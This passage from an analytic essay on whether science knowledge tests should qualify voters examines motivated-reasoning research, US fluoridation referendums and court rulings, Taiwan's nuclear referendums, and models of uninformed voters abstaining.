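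Pennycook and colleagues tried to produce motivated reasoning directly. In two experiments with about 1,700 people in total, they asked half the participants to view arguments about climate change "through a political lens". If good reasoners use their skill to defend their party, the instruction should have divided them the most. Good reasoners were more divided than poor reasoners without the instruction, but the difference was smaller with it, clearly in one experiment and less certainly in the other. However, an instruction from a researcher is a weak substitute for pressure from friends, and some participants may have taken it as a hint to be careful.

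Good evidence shows that better-informed Americans are more divided about climate change, but it does not show that they are worse at judging evidence. They may be more divided because they have spent more years reading about the subject in sources that their own side trusts. If so, an exam would produce voters who read tables more accurately but have about the same political bias as everyone else.

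### Liking science and agreeing on a policy

The broadest evidence in favour of scientific literacy comes from a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more about science had more positive attitudes to it in 143 of 144 countries. The exception was Morocco, and the researchers couldn't find an error in the data that would explain it.

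The relationship was weak. After adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, someone one standard deviation higher in literacy was about 0.16 standard deviations more positive about science. A 2008 analysis of earlier surveys, mostly from richer countries, had found almost the same figure. The literacy measure was crude because the survey's designers had written the questions for other purposes. It recorded whether people thought studying diseases was part of science, whether they said they understood a definition of science, and whether they had heard of vaccines. Sturgis and colleagues argue that a better test would probably show a stronger relationship. They also accept that liking science may lead people to learn more about it.

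They measured attitudes with very general questions about whether scientists' work benefits most people in the country, whether it benefits people like the respondent, and whether science will improve life for the next generation. Someone could say yes to all three and still vote against a reactor because of its cost. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Kahan's, since scientifically literate people in both American camps could admire science in general while disagreeing about what scientists have found on climate change.

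Even general trust in science can split along party lines. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that recent changes in public trust come from the political sides moving apart over a long period, not from a general loss of confidence.

The political divide over climate change extends beyond the United States, but in most places it seems modest. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, people in 60 countries rated their belief in climate change out of 100. The more liberal half averaged 80.7 and the more conservative half 74.2. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* compares politicians with citizens in eight countries, 18,995 people in all. Belief in human-caused climate change was more than two points lower on a seven-point scale at the far right than at the far left, while education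 made almost no difference. Politicians were more divided than the citizens they represent, so leaving climate policy to elected representatives would not avoid the divide.

### Does teaching people facts change their minds?

A weakness of all these surveys is that the science quiz had little to do with the issue. *Political divide on climate policies is linked to a measurable gap* (Petrova, 2026) describes three surveys by the psychologists Christopher Stockus and Ethan Zell that tested knowledge of climate change itself. About 430 Americans and 216 Britons marked ten statements true or false. Democrats did better than Republicans, and Labour supporters better than Conservatives. People who scored higher were also more concerned about the environment, and people who were more concerned supported climate policies more.

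A loyal Democrat might accept some of the true statements, such as the one linking warming to extreme weather, without knowing much. Other statements tested knowledge more fairly, such as the false claim that the hole in the ozone layer is a main cause of warming. But the surveys can't show that knowledge changes people's views, because those who already care about the climate may read more about it. As Petrova notes, researchers would need to teach people something and see whether their opinions changed.

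Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that almost no Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. In their experiments, short lessons on the mechanism, some only a few minutes long, made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept climate change. This is strong evidence against the idea that science lessons push people further apart. But misleading statistics made people less likely to accept climate change, so a campaign could use the same method to do harm.

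Policy views seem harder to change than beliefs about facts. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants then estimated that agreement much more accurately, and they believed in climate change and worried about it slightly more. The message did not directly increase their support for public action. It corrected more errors among right-leaning people, who had started with more.

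Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found in 2022 that articles about climate science made Americans' beliefs more accurate, but the effect faded over the following weeks, and sceptical opinion pieces could undo it. The Americans who readily accepted basic science in the 2025 study responded as soon as they heard the answer, so their replies are weak evidence of what they would believe by polling day.

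A lesson shortly before a vote could therefore correct many factual mistakes, but people who still disagree about a carbon tax afterwards may be disagreeing about who should pay for it. This is a reason to offer lessons to everyone, but not a reason to require an exam, which would exclude people who haven't learned the facts even though many would accept them within minutes.

### Gibbons's defence of epistocracy

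Critics of epistocracy such as Michael Hannon and Paul Gunn use research on motivated reasoning to argue against giving knowledgeable citizens more power. These citizens tend to be more partisan and to look for evidence that supports their views, so a knowledge test might replace ignorant voters with dogmatic ones.

Gibbons replies in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* that this research can't show that democracy makes better decisions, because that depends on how much harm ignorance does compared with bias, and the psychologists measured only bias. Knowing less doesn't make people moderate. Taber and Lodge, whose experiments the critics rely on, found that the least informed third of their participants held views just as extreme as those of the best informed. The least informed seemed less biased mainly because they lacked the motivation and ability to defend their opinions.

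Gibbons also doubts that an open mind is always good, since a voter who is right shouldn't give way to a weak argument. Less informed voters, for example, respond more to the state of the economy, but the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters often judge a president by the last few months and forget the earlier years.

The people counted as knowledgeable in these experiments had often only scored above average on a short quiz. One Italian study used three questions, two of them about the names of officeholders. Gibbons argues that we can learn little from such results about the specialists who would sit on a veto council, but concedes that nobody has shown that specialists are less biased.

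The reasoning tests that Gibbons suggests for a council would be too expensive to give to a whole electorate. Cheap puzzles like the bat and ball might select the wrong people if those who solve them are also more partisan. Gibbons therefore accepts that the objection may defeat the case for a competence exam or for extra votes for the knowledgeable, and defends only smaller bodies, the lottery and simulated votes.

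That may concede too much, given the results Stagnaro and colleagues published a year later. If numerate voters are no more biased than others, an exam would not fill the electorate with dogmatists. But its supporters would still have to explain why reading the evidence somewhat better, with the same political bias, justifies taking away other people's votes.

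## Seventy years of votes on fluoridated water

American communities have voted many times since the early 1950s on fluoridation, the addition of fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay. Most dentists and doctors have usually been on the same side. The effects of fluoridation are easier to check than those of a climate policy, which may take decades to appear. If a town votes fluoridation out, dentists can count the cavities in its children's teeth a few years later. The evidence has also changed since the 1950s, so the votes are a good way to judge how well the answers to a science exam written in one decade would have matched later evidence.

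### What fluoride does and who backed it

Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals in tooth enamel. Fluoride in saliva helps the enamel regain them. In the 1930s the US dentist H. Trendley Dean found that children had much less decay in towns whose water naturally contained about one milligram of fluoride per litre. Much higher concentrations caused fluorosis, which stains teeth.

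In January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding powdered sodium fluoride to its water, according to Distillations' *Pipe Dreams* (2011). Dentists planned to compare the city's children with those of nearby Muskegon, which added none. But after six years Muskegon demanded fluoride too, according to American City & County's *Fluoride*, and the comparison ended. Loe, who directed the National Institute of Dental Research, reported in *The Fluoridation Status of U.S. Public Water Supplies* that tooth decay among children born in Grand Rapids fell to less than half its earlier level within ten years. He also reported that 75 national science and health organisations endorsed fluoridation by the mid-1980s, and that it could cost as little as 15 cents per person a year.

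### How the votes went

At first, local governments made most of the decisions about fluoridation, and in 1956 only about 6% of communities had settled the matter by referendum. When voters did decide, they often rejected it. *The Politics of Fluoridation in Seven California Cities* (Mueller, 1966) reports that 11 Californian communities had approved fluoridation at the ballot box and more than 25 had rejected it. Supporters had won two of at least 16 referendums held in the state since 1957.

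Mueller thought fluoridation had several political handicaps. The benefits were remote and statistical, and they went to children, who couldn't vote, while everyone had to drink the water. Its main sponsors were health professionals with little experience of politics, so voters had no familiar party or politician to go by. The two sides also couldn't easily compromise, since a town can't fluoridate only the water that children drink.

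Loe's figures for the early 1980s compare referendums with decisions by city councils and other governing bodies:

| Who decided, 1980–83 | For fluoridation | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 23 | 69 | 25% |
| Governing bodies | 93 | 42 | 69% |

Part of this gap probably reflects where referendums took place. Opponents could often force one by collecting signatures, and they had most reason to do so in towns where many people already disliked fluoridation.

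Voters in San Antonio, Texas, rejected fluoridation by 68% to 32% in 1966, according to Scudder and Spitzer in *San Antonio's Battle Over Fluoridation*. In 1985 the city council approved it by 7 votes to 4, and opponents petitioned for a referendum. One of their television advertisements showed a skeleton's hand holding a glass of water, and another portrayed fluoride as a can of rat poison. Voters overturned the council's decision by 52% to 48%. They approved fluoridation in 2000.

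Supporters of fluoridation did better elsewhere too. *When public action undermines public health* reports that they lost just over 40% of US referendums between 1989 and 1994. The American Dental Association, which campaigns for fluoridation, says in *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) that most fluoridation votes now succeed.

### Alienation, confusion and town government

*Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote*, a 1969 column in The Washington Post, called fluoridation "one of the most intricate technical questions ever submitted to popular decision". Its defeats at the polls puzzled social scientists, and *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) reviewed their explanations.

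According to the most popular theory, alienation, people who felt powerless voted against fluoridation to strike back at experts and officials. Researchers found such resentment in opponents' leaflets and in small surveys. But leaflet writers may not resemble voters, and the theory doesn't explain why opinion changed so much during campaigns. Early polls often showed large majorities for fluoridation in towns that later rejected it.

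The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky had a better explanation for those changes. He argued in 1968 that voters heard people who sounded like experts on both sides and couldn't tell, for example, that the American Dental Association carried more scientific weight than the American Academy of Nutrition. He thought they voted no to be safe because they weren't sure whom to believe. An information shortcut failed here, as one may have with California's renewable energy measure in 2008.

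If Sapolsky was right, confusion should protect fluoridation when the proposal on the ballot is to ban it. A 1976 vote in Oregon fits this prediction. Rosenstein, Isman and colleagues describe in *Fighting the Latest Challenge to Fluoridation in Oregon* how supporters of fluoridation commissioned a Portland poll that found 55% in favour. The supporters expected that figure to fall and knew of Mueller's later finding that the side wanting change is at a disadvantage. So they gave up on a Portland referendum and worked to defeat a statewide anti-fluoridation measure, which lost by 57% to 43%.

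The campaigners' opponents had cited an outdated law in the measure, which would therefore have repealed some rules against water pollution. The campaigners publicised this mistake rather than teaching people about teeth, and they avoided technical subjects in two televised debates. Oregonians kept the policy that most dentists recommended, but many may have voted that way to keep rivers clean.

In *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), the sociologists Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal examined the role of local government in fluoridation decisions in more than 700 cities. They found that fluoridation had the best chance of adoption where strong party organisations ran the city and ordinary residents had little influence. Stable working-class cities adopted it most easily. Where local elections were non-partisan and residents could more easily get involved, fluoridation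 was more likely to go to a referendum and lose.

They also found that "the most educated communities have most trouble with fluoridation". Because this finding compares towns, it does not rule out that better-educated voters were more likely to support fluoridation. Educated middle-class towns tended to have the kind of government that gave opponents an opportunity to fight it. Studies of individuals had mixed results. One from 1955 found that opponents were less likely to have finished high school, while William Gamson found in 1961 that people with very little schooling and people with a great deal both favoured fluoridation more than those in between.

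Some researchers concluded that the public should not decide on fluoridation. Martin reports that Morris Davis argued in 1959 that people should not decide scientific issues until they understood the scientific method, which is close to a scientific literacy requirement. Martin replies that officials in much of Europe made the decision without referendums, heard from experts and mostly rejected fluoridation. Denmark's environment minister, for example, said that questions about health and the environment remained open. Taking the decision away from voters therefore doesn't guarantee the result that American dentists wanted.

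Martin also objects that sociologists assumed fluoridation was right and looked only for what was wrong with its opponents. This complaint is fair, because someone can accept that fluoride protects teeth and still prefer to buy tablets. But Martin gives a lot of attention to scientists who doubted the early trials, and later reviews have mostly confirmed that fluoridation prevented a great deal of decay in those years.

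### Antigo, Calgary and learning from results

Antigo, a Wisconsin town of fewer than 10,000 people, began fluoridating its water in 1949 and voted to stop in 1960, after opponents warned that small doses would build up in the body. Before fluoridation stopped, the State Board of Health examined the teeth of 600 schoolchildren, according to TIME. When the board did another survey four years after the vote, cavities had risen by 92% among kindergarten children, 183% among second graders and 41% among fourth graders. Residents had also noticed their dentists' bills, and they voted to bring fluoride back.

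A before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in diet or in how strictly examiners counted cavities, but such changes can't easily explain increases this large. The fourth graders had drunk fluoridated water until they were about five, which may be why their teeth were least affected.

Antigo's residents could learn from this without passing a science test, because they had a survey from before the change, another from afterwards and a decision they could reverse. Even Lippmann thought the public could do roughly this much. But the voters learned through cavities in children who had no vote.

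The same thing happened on a much larger scale in Calgary, Canada, where the council stopped fluoridation in 2011. The health researcher Lindsay McLaren and colleagues later compared about 2,600 seven-year-olds there with a similar number in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridation. In 2018–19, 64.8% of the Calgary children had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55.1% in Edmonton, and the gap had widened since Calgary stopped. Results for permanent teeth were less clear, as one would expect at that age. In a 2021 plebiscite, 62% of Calgary's voters supported bringing fluoride back, and the city did so in 2025. The comparison with Edmonton makes Calgary stronger evidence than Antigo about the effect on teeth, but Calgary is weaker evidence about voters because they were reversing the council's decision rather than their own.

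Stopping fluoridation doesn't always do this much damage. Researchers found no clear rise in tooth decay in Kuopio, Finland, after the city stopped in 1992, probably because Finnish children had good dental care and used fluoride toothpaste.

Voters also seem to learn more from losing fluoride than from having it. *The challenge of a fluoridation referendum* (1993) describes how residents of Comox and Courtenay, in British Columbia, voted to end fluoridation in 1992 after more than 20 years of it. Where few children have bad teeth, parents can easily conclude that fluoride is unnecessary, because nobody can see the cavities it has prevented.

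Some Wisconsin towns may now be repeating Antigo's experience. Nearly 80 of the state's community water systems have stopped fluoridating, 28 of them since 2020, according to Urban Milwaukee. In April 2026, voters in the village of DeForest removed a trustee who had opposed fluoride, and the next month the board voted 4–2 to restore it, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *The Return of Fluoride to DeForest, WI* (2026).

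### Portland in 2013

Supporters of fluoridation in Portland, Oregon, had most of the advantages that earlier campaigns had lacked. All five city commissioners had voted for it, health groups and many communities of colour backed it, and supporters raised three times as much money as opponents. They still lost by 60% to 40%, according to Reason's *Portland, Ore., Votes Against Water Fluoridation*. It was the city's fourth rejection of fluoridation since 1956.

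Portland has many graduates, and opponents of fluoridation there used scientific research as well as talk of poison and plots. They cited a 2012 analysis in which Anna Choi, Philippe Grandjean and colleagues combined 27 studies, nearly all from China, and found that children in high-fluoride areas had lower IQ scores. Many of those children had drunk water with far more fluoride than Portland planned to use. Voters needed to know about the dose to judge the argument, and explaining it took much longer than saying "Harvard researchers found lower IQs".

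*Referendum opposition to fluoridation and health literacy* compared results from voting precincts in Portland, San Antonio and Wichita, Kansas, with measures of health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. Support for fluoridation was about 12 percentage points higher in precincts that were one standard deviation higher in health literacy. That fits Sapolsky's theory, but the study compared precincts, so it can't show which residents voted yes. It also can't show whether knowledge, rather than income or trust in doctors, made the difference.

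Two more Oregon cities voted against fluoridation in November 2024. About 58% of voters in Hillsboro rejected it, and about 52% in Lebanon voted to end a programme that had run since 2001, according to OPB's *2 Oregon ballot measures tied to fluoride in drinking water fail* (2024).

### Smaller benefits and a dispute about IQ

The case for fluoridation is weaker than it was in 1955, mainly because almost everyone can now get fluoride from toothpaste. A 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, found that in studies from 1975 or earlier, fluoridation spared children an average of 2.1 decayed, missing or filled baby teeth. In newer studies the average was about a quarter of a tooth, and the true effect could have been zero. That estimate comes from only two studies, with 2,908 children in total. The Bend Bulletin reported that one of the reviewers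 warned against using the results to justify removing fluoride. The benefit may be larger than average for children who rarely brush their teeth or see a dentist.

The evidence on possible harm changed too. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a US government body that assesses chemicals, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water is associated with lower IQ in children. The recommended US level is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the NTP found too little evidence to say whether that level affects IQ. The studies it reviewed came from other countries, including China, India and Mexico, where natural fluoride levels can be high.

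The gap between 0.7 and 1.5 is fairly narrow, since someone who drinks twice as much water as average takes in about twice as much fluoride. Rivka Green and colleagues also reported in 2019 that among 512 Canadian mother-child pairs, some of them in fluoridated cities, higher fluoride in the mother's urine during pregnancy was associated with lower IQ in boys but not in girls. Critics questioned whether a link found only in boys was real.

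Larger American studies have since been reassuring. In 2025 John Robert Warren and colleagues published an analysis of almost 27,000 people who had been in high school in 1980. Those who had grown up with recommended levels of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who had not, and no worse on tests of memory and thinking at about age 60. The researchers inferred fluoride intake from where people went to school, so they may have misclassified those whose families had moved. Another large US study, in 2026, also found no harm at the recommended level. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that water fluoridated at 0.7 milligrams per litre harms children's intelligence, but the case that a town with good dental care needs it is also weaker than before.

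### Courts and legislatures take over

In 2016 opponents of fluoridation, including the environmental group Food & Water Watch, also petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban it under a law on toxic chemicals. The agency refused, and they sued. In September 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an "unreasonable risk" and ordered the EPA to respond.

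The EPA normally wants people's exposure to a chemical to be about ten times lower than the level known to cause harm. Chen held that exposure to fluoride came too close to that level, though he did not find that fluoridated water was certain to hurt anyone. Scientists can estimate the harmful level, but the size of the safety margin is partly a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

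On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order, explaining in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that judges should decide cases on the evidence the two sides choose to present. After a first trial in 2020, Chen had paused the case for a year and a half to wait for new studies and the final NTP report. Both sides then asked for a ruling based on the first trial alone, but Chen insisted on seeing the report and held a second trial. The appeals judges called this a "takeover" and told the lower court to decide again using only the first trial's evidence, and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue.

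The panel did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*). The EPA had appealed on legal grounds and had not asked the court to review the science, according to Mondaq's *Appellate court vacates and remands district court decision in TSCA fluoride case*. In August, Food & Water Watch (2026) asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal.

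The rule that defeated Chen protects people from judges who look for evidence to support one side. Here, it means a court has to judge the risk without the final NTP report or any later study, all of which a town voting tomorrow could use. So a court may examine evidence more carefully than voters do, but it might not have the best evidence.

State legislatures have moved faster. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed in May. Utah's ban overrode local voters, including those in Salt Lake County, who had approved fluoridation in 2000. The EPA announced its own review of the health evidence in April 2025. The agency can lower the limit on fluoride in drinking water, which has been 4 milligrams per litre since 1986, but federal law doesn't let it require towns to add any.

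### Medication without consent

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication". Conservative groups in Wisconsin made a similar complaint almost as soon as fluoridation began, according to Mazur (2001). They objected to mass medication and saw fluoridation as a step towards socialism. When the council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 to end fluoridation in September 2026, members said the city shouldn't force it on residents (Charniak, 2026, *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*).

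Opponents often accept chlorine, because it makes the water safe to drink, but object to fluoride because its purpose is to treat the people who drink it. Data on cavities cannot refute this objection. Supporters reply that a community may protect its members' health even against some people's wishes, a position the American Dental Association still defends. Courts have usually sided with the supporters. Loe counted more than 30 completed cases between 1953 and 1985 in which fluoridation survived. One judge wrote that liberty means "the absence of arbitrary restraint, not immunity from reasonable regulations".

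Few opponents rely on consent alone. *From Evidence to Engagement* reports interviews with 14 people, most of them opponents. Thirteen thought fluoridation posed health risks, and 10 saw no significant benefit. Only four said they would not accept it under any condition. One participant said that "no amount of benefit would justify mass medication without consent". The sample is much too small to show how common each view is, but it suggests that better evidence could change some opponents' minds and not others'.

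The facts also affect how strong the objection is. Without any change in values, a parent who dislikes compulsion might have voted for fluoridation in 1955, to save a child two bad teeth, but vote against it in 2026, when it would save a quarter of one and toothpaste prevents much of the same decay. But small children can't choose toothpaste for themselves, and those whose parents don't buy it would lose the most if fluoridation ended. Fluoridated salt, which Switzerland uses, gives families a choice but still depends on parents choosing to buy it.

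### What an exam would have asked

An exam for fluoridation voters would have needed different questions, and sometimes different answers, in each period:

| Year | Possible question | Likely "correct" answer | How the answer looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Does fluoridated water cut children's tooth decay by about half? | Yes | Right for 1955, much too high now |
| 2013 | Is there good evidence that fluoride can lower IQ? | No | Too simple, because the NTP later accepted a link above 1.5 mg/L |
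| 2026 | Does water at 0.7 mg/L lower children's IQ? | Probably not | Large US studies support it, but the NTP found too little evidence to decide |

In 1977, Rochele Arcus-Ting, Richard Tessler and James Wright reported on a quiz of this kind given to people who had signed an anti-fluoridation petition in Massachusetts. Signers who opposed fluoridation did worse on its twelve statements than signers who said they favoured it. As Martin points out, the answers counted as correct included agreeing that fluoridation could reduce children's cavities by 50–60% and disagreeing that its long-term effects "have not been thoroughly tested". Some reputable scientists disputed both answers even then. The approved answer on cavities is now decades out of date, and government scientists are still studying the long-term effects.

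In 1955 an exam might have helped fluoridation, since the benefits were large and many of the alarming claims were false. But given Gamson's finding about education, the people who passed might not have been much more favourable than everyone else. San Antonio's 1985 vote was so close that even a small difference could have reversed it.

Portland's vote was not close, but the health literacy figures allow a rough estimate of how an exam would have changed the result. Suppose the pattern among precincts also held among individual voters, and an exam admitted only the more literate half. Average literacy would rise by about 0.8 standard deviations and support for fluoridation by about 10 points, from 40% to roughly 50%. Even on these generous assumptions, excluding half the voters would have produced only a tie. The exam would probably also have excluded a larger share of poorer residents,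 whose children had the most to gain from fluoridation.

A better exam could have asked how Portland's planned fluoride level compared with the levels in the Chinese studies. That question would have tested for the most important mistake in the IQ argument, and its answer would still be correct today. But the city could instead have printed both levels in the voters' pamphlet that Oregon already mails to every household.

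By 2026, a test for voters would not have covered many of the people making decisions about fluoridation. Legislators banned it in Utah and Florida, a judge ordered the EPA to act against it, and nine council members decided the question in Two Rivers. An exam could have tested whether those council members knew how much fluoride was in the water, but it could not have determined whether the city had the right to add it.

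## Nuclear power decided by voters in Taiwan and by a citizens' panel in South Korea

American legislators and judges have taken many decisions about fluoride away from voters, but Taiwan has asked its voters about nuclear power four times since 2018. South Korea's government faced a similar decision in 2017, about two partly built reactors, and passed it to a citizens' panel. The panel's members had briefings, about a month to study the question and a good reason to pay attention, whereas Taiwanese voters could learn as much or as little as they liked.

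### Four referendums in eight years

Nuclear plants supplied more than half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has long opposed them, returned to power in 2016 and planned to close all the working reactors by 2025, as their 40-year licences ran out. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), supports nuclear power. A referendum in Taiwan passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and at least a quarter of all eligible voters vote yes.

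| Date | Proposal | Yes | No | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of eligible voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2018 | Repeal the legal deadline of 2025 for closing all reactors | 5,895,560 | 4,014,215 | 54.8% | 29.8% | Passed |
| 18 December 2021 | Start up the mothballed Lungmen plant | 3,804,755 | 4,262,451 | 41.1% | 19.2% | Failed |
| 23 August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if the regulator confirms that it is safe | 4,341,432 | 1,511,693 | 29.5% | 21.7% | Failed |
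| 28 November 2026 | Use nuclear power to boost the economy and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 62.8% | 37.2% | Passed |

The 2018 vote was the only one of that day's ten referendums to repeal a law, and so the only one that bound the government, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. The deadline lost its force on 2 December, according to the notes in 立法院's *電業法* (2019). But the result did not oblige anyone to extend a licence. In January 2019 the economics minister ruled out extensions and restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), and the last reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025 as planned.

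Neither of the next two votes changed policy. In 2021 the no side won and Lungmen stayed sealed, according to Taipei Times' *Voters say ‘no’ to all four referendum questions*. In 2025 the yes side won almost three-quarters of the valid votes but fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, according to Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025).

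On 4 December, the election commission declared that the 2026 proposal had passed, as 三立新聞網's *審議廢「非核家園」結果！中選會正式宣告通過* (2026) reported. Its legal effect is weaker than that of the 2018 vote. 林 (2026) explains in *核電公投通過後呢？* that the president and the responsible agencies must take the steps needed to carry out the policy and can't reverse it for two years. But because voters approved a policy rather than repealing a law, the Environmental Basic Act still commits the government to a nuclear-free homeland until legislators amend it. The DPP legislator Chen Pei-yu complained that the opposition, which has a legislative majority, could have removed that clause without paying for a referendum, according to 李 (2026) in *廢除非核家園公投過關*.

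Voters did not choose a reactor or a restart date. Taipower, the state-owned utility, still needs a new licence from the Nuclear Safety Commission to restart Maanshan. The commission approved Taipower's restart plan in September, two months before the vote, but has yet to review ageing equipment, radiation and earthquake resistance. The inspections will take 18 months to two years, and the plant could reopen in 2028 at the earliest, according to 愛傳媒's *743萬票挺廢非核家園！* (2026). The cabinet also wants a solution for the waste and "social consensus" before the plant restarts.

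So the electorate settled whether Taiwan should be willing to use nuclear power. Engineers will judge whether a 40-year-old reactor can withstand an earthquake, by standards the voters did not set. An exam on reactor physics would have tested voters on the part of the question left to engineers.

### How the election date decided the result

The two referendums that passed were held alongside local elections, and the two that failed were held on their own. In 2021 voters rejected, by 51% to 49%, a KMT proposal to combine referendums with national elections when the dates were close (Taipei Times, 2021). A 2025 change in the law allowed them to be held together again, and Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the outcome to the higher turnout.

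The yes side's share of valid votes fell from 74% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, but the number of yes votes rose by 3.1 million. At 62% support, a proposal passes only if about 40% of eligible voters cast valid votes. Fewer than 30% voted in 2025.

Low turnout in 2025 did not mean that few people opposed the proposal. About 4.3 million people voted no in 2021 and 4.6 million in 2026, compared with 1.5 million in 2025. A no vote that August could have mattered only if more than five million people voted yes and even more voted no. Opponents who thought this unlikely had little reason to vote. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform (2025), an alliance of anti-nuclear groups, instead attributed the low turnout to people being tired of party quarrels.

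The parties had their own reasons to care about the date. Chew (2026) reports in *The political power struggles behind Taiwan’s referendum on nuclear power* that political scientists thought the opposition hoped nuclear power would bring conservative voters out for the local elections. A proposal to legalise caning for serious crimes would have served the same purpose, but the election commission rejected it.

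### What Taiwan's voters knew

Voters' interest in these votes is easier to document than their knowledge. *四大公投、政黨競爭與台灣民主* (游, 2021) reports a poll of 1,078 adults, taken a month before the 2021 referendums, in which 62% cared about the results and 31% did not. A centre at National Taiwan University tested knowledge in 2018, and more than four in ten respondents thought nuclear power was the island's main source of electricity. The main source was coal, and nuclear plants supplied about a tenth of the electricity.

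People who made this mistake would have overestimated the risk of blackouts from closing the reactors, and that might have given them a reason to vote yes that year. But the survey can't show how they voted, and people who think reactors power most of the island may also worry more about nuclear waste.

The 2026 campaign was a poor opportunity to learn. Legislators rewrote the question on the day they approved it. The final version asked whether the government should use nuclear power to revitalise the economy "as a means of abolishing" the nuclear-free policy, which is backwards, since abolishing the policy is a means of using nuclear power. Anti-nuclear groups said that many people first heard of the referendum from the official bulletin and couldn't see how the parts of the question fitted together, according to 劉 (2026), in *核電公投通過*. These groups had lost and had a motive to say so, but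 the political scientist Wei-hao Huang also told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), that the subject barely came up, even in KMT leaflets. Voters who wanted more information could watch five televised debates, listed in 報新聞's *公投第22案11/28投票 廢除非核家園怎麼投？* (2026).

The law professor Lin Jia-he told Chew that a Swiss referendum usually takes three to five years from proposal to vote. Taiwan's took place three months after its official announcement. Switzerland may soon vote on whether to lift its ban on new reactors, in force since 2018. Parliament has agreed to lift it, but opponents have handed in over 131,800 signatures, more than the 50,000 needed to force a referendum. The earliest possible date for a vote is 28 February 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026).

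Living near a nuclear site is another source of knowledge. 林 (2026) reports in *「廢除非核家園」公投通過之後呢？* that only two districts voted no in 2026. Gongliao, where the Lungmen plant stands, did so by 3,036 votes to 2,405, and Orchid Island, which stores low-level radioactive waste, by 1,004 to 991. Hengchun, where the Maanshan plant stands, was not among them. Residents of Gongliao and Orchid Island may know something about nuclear sites that the rest of Taiwan doesn't, or they may simply object to bearing the burden. Both are reasons to want their votes, and a science exam wouldn't measure either.

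### Why an uninformed voter might abstain

Some of the Taiwanese who stayed at home in 2025 may have felt that they knew too little to vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) why this can be a sensible reason to abstain even when voting takes no time or effort. In their model, unlike in Downs's theory, people abstain to avoid doing harm.

Suppose three residents vote on restarting a reactor. They all want it to run if it is safe and to stay shut if it isn't. One is an engineer who knows the answer. The others, a baker and a teacher, can only guess. If only the engineer votes, the result is always right. If the baker votes too, half the time the baker guesses wrong and a coin toss has to break the tie, so the group is right 75% of the time. If all three vote, the group is still right only 75% of the time, because the baker and the teacher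 outvote the engineer whenever both guess wrong.

The baker's vote changes the result only when it is a mistake. The baker can avoid this "curse" by leaving the decision to the engineer.

If two plant workers join the vote and will support the restart whatever the danger, they win even when the reactor is unsafe, as long as the baker and the teacher still abstain. The baker and the teacher should instead vote against the restart, which cancels out the workers' votes and lets the engineer decide again. They don't have to know anything about reactors to do this, but they have to know how the workers will vote.

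People do seem to behave somewhat like this. Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey reported in 2010 that uninformed players in laboratory elections usually abstained, but when there were partisans, tended to vote against them. David Dreyer Lassen found evidence in a 2000 Copenhagen referendum on whether to give every district its own council. Four of the city's fifteen districts had already tried the idea, so people there knew more about it. Lassen estimated that being informed made someone about 20 percentage points more likely to vote.

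If mainly uninformed people abstained, low turnout would act as the voluntary knowledge requirement in McMurray's model, with no examiner for a party to control. Taiwan's figures are only weak evidence that this happens, because so many opponents had another reason to stay at home in 2025. Spoiled ballots are slightly better evidence. In 2026, when people had come out to elect mayors anyway, 567,352 referendum ballots were blank or invalid, or 4.5% of the total. The figure in 2025 was 0.9%, according to the election commission's results table (中選會, *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表*, 2025). Some of the extra ballots probably came from people with no opinion, and others from people who made a mistake.

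Even so, more than 95% of the ballots in 2026 were valid. Holding the votes together probably removed most of any filter that had existed, much as postal voting brought less informed people into Swiss referendums.

Voluntary abstention also would not filter out a voter who is wrongly sure that reactors generate most of Taiwan's electricity. And because people with less money and schooling vote less often in many countries, it can skew the electorate as much as an exam would. Unlike people excluded by an exam, though, those who stayed at home in 2025 did not need permission to vote in 2026.

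### Should turnout decide who has the last word?

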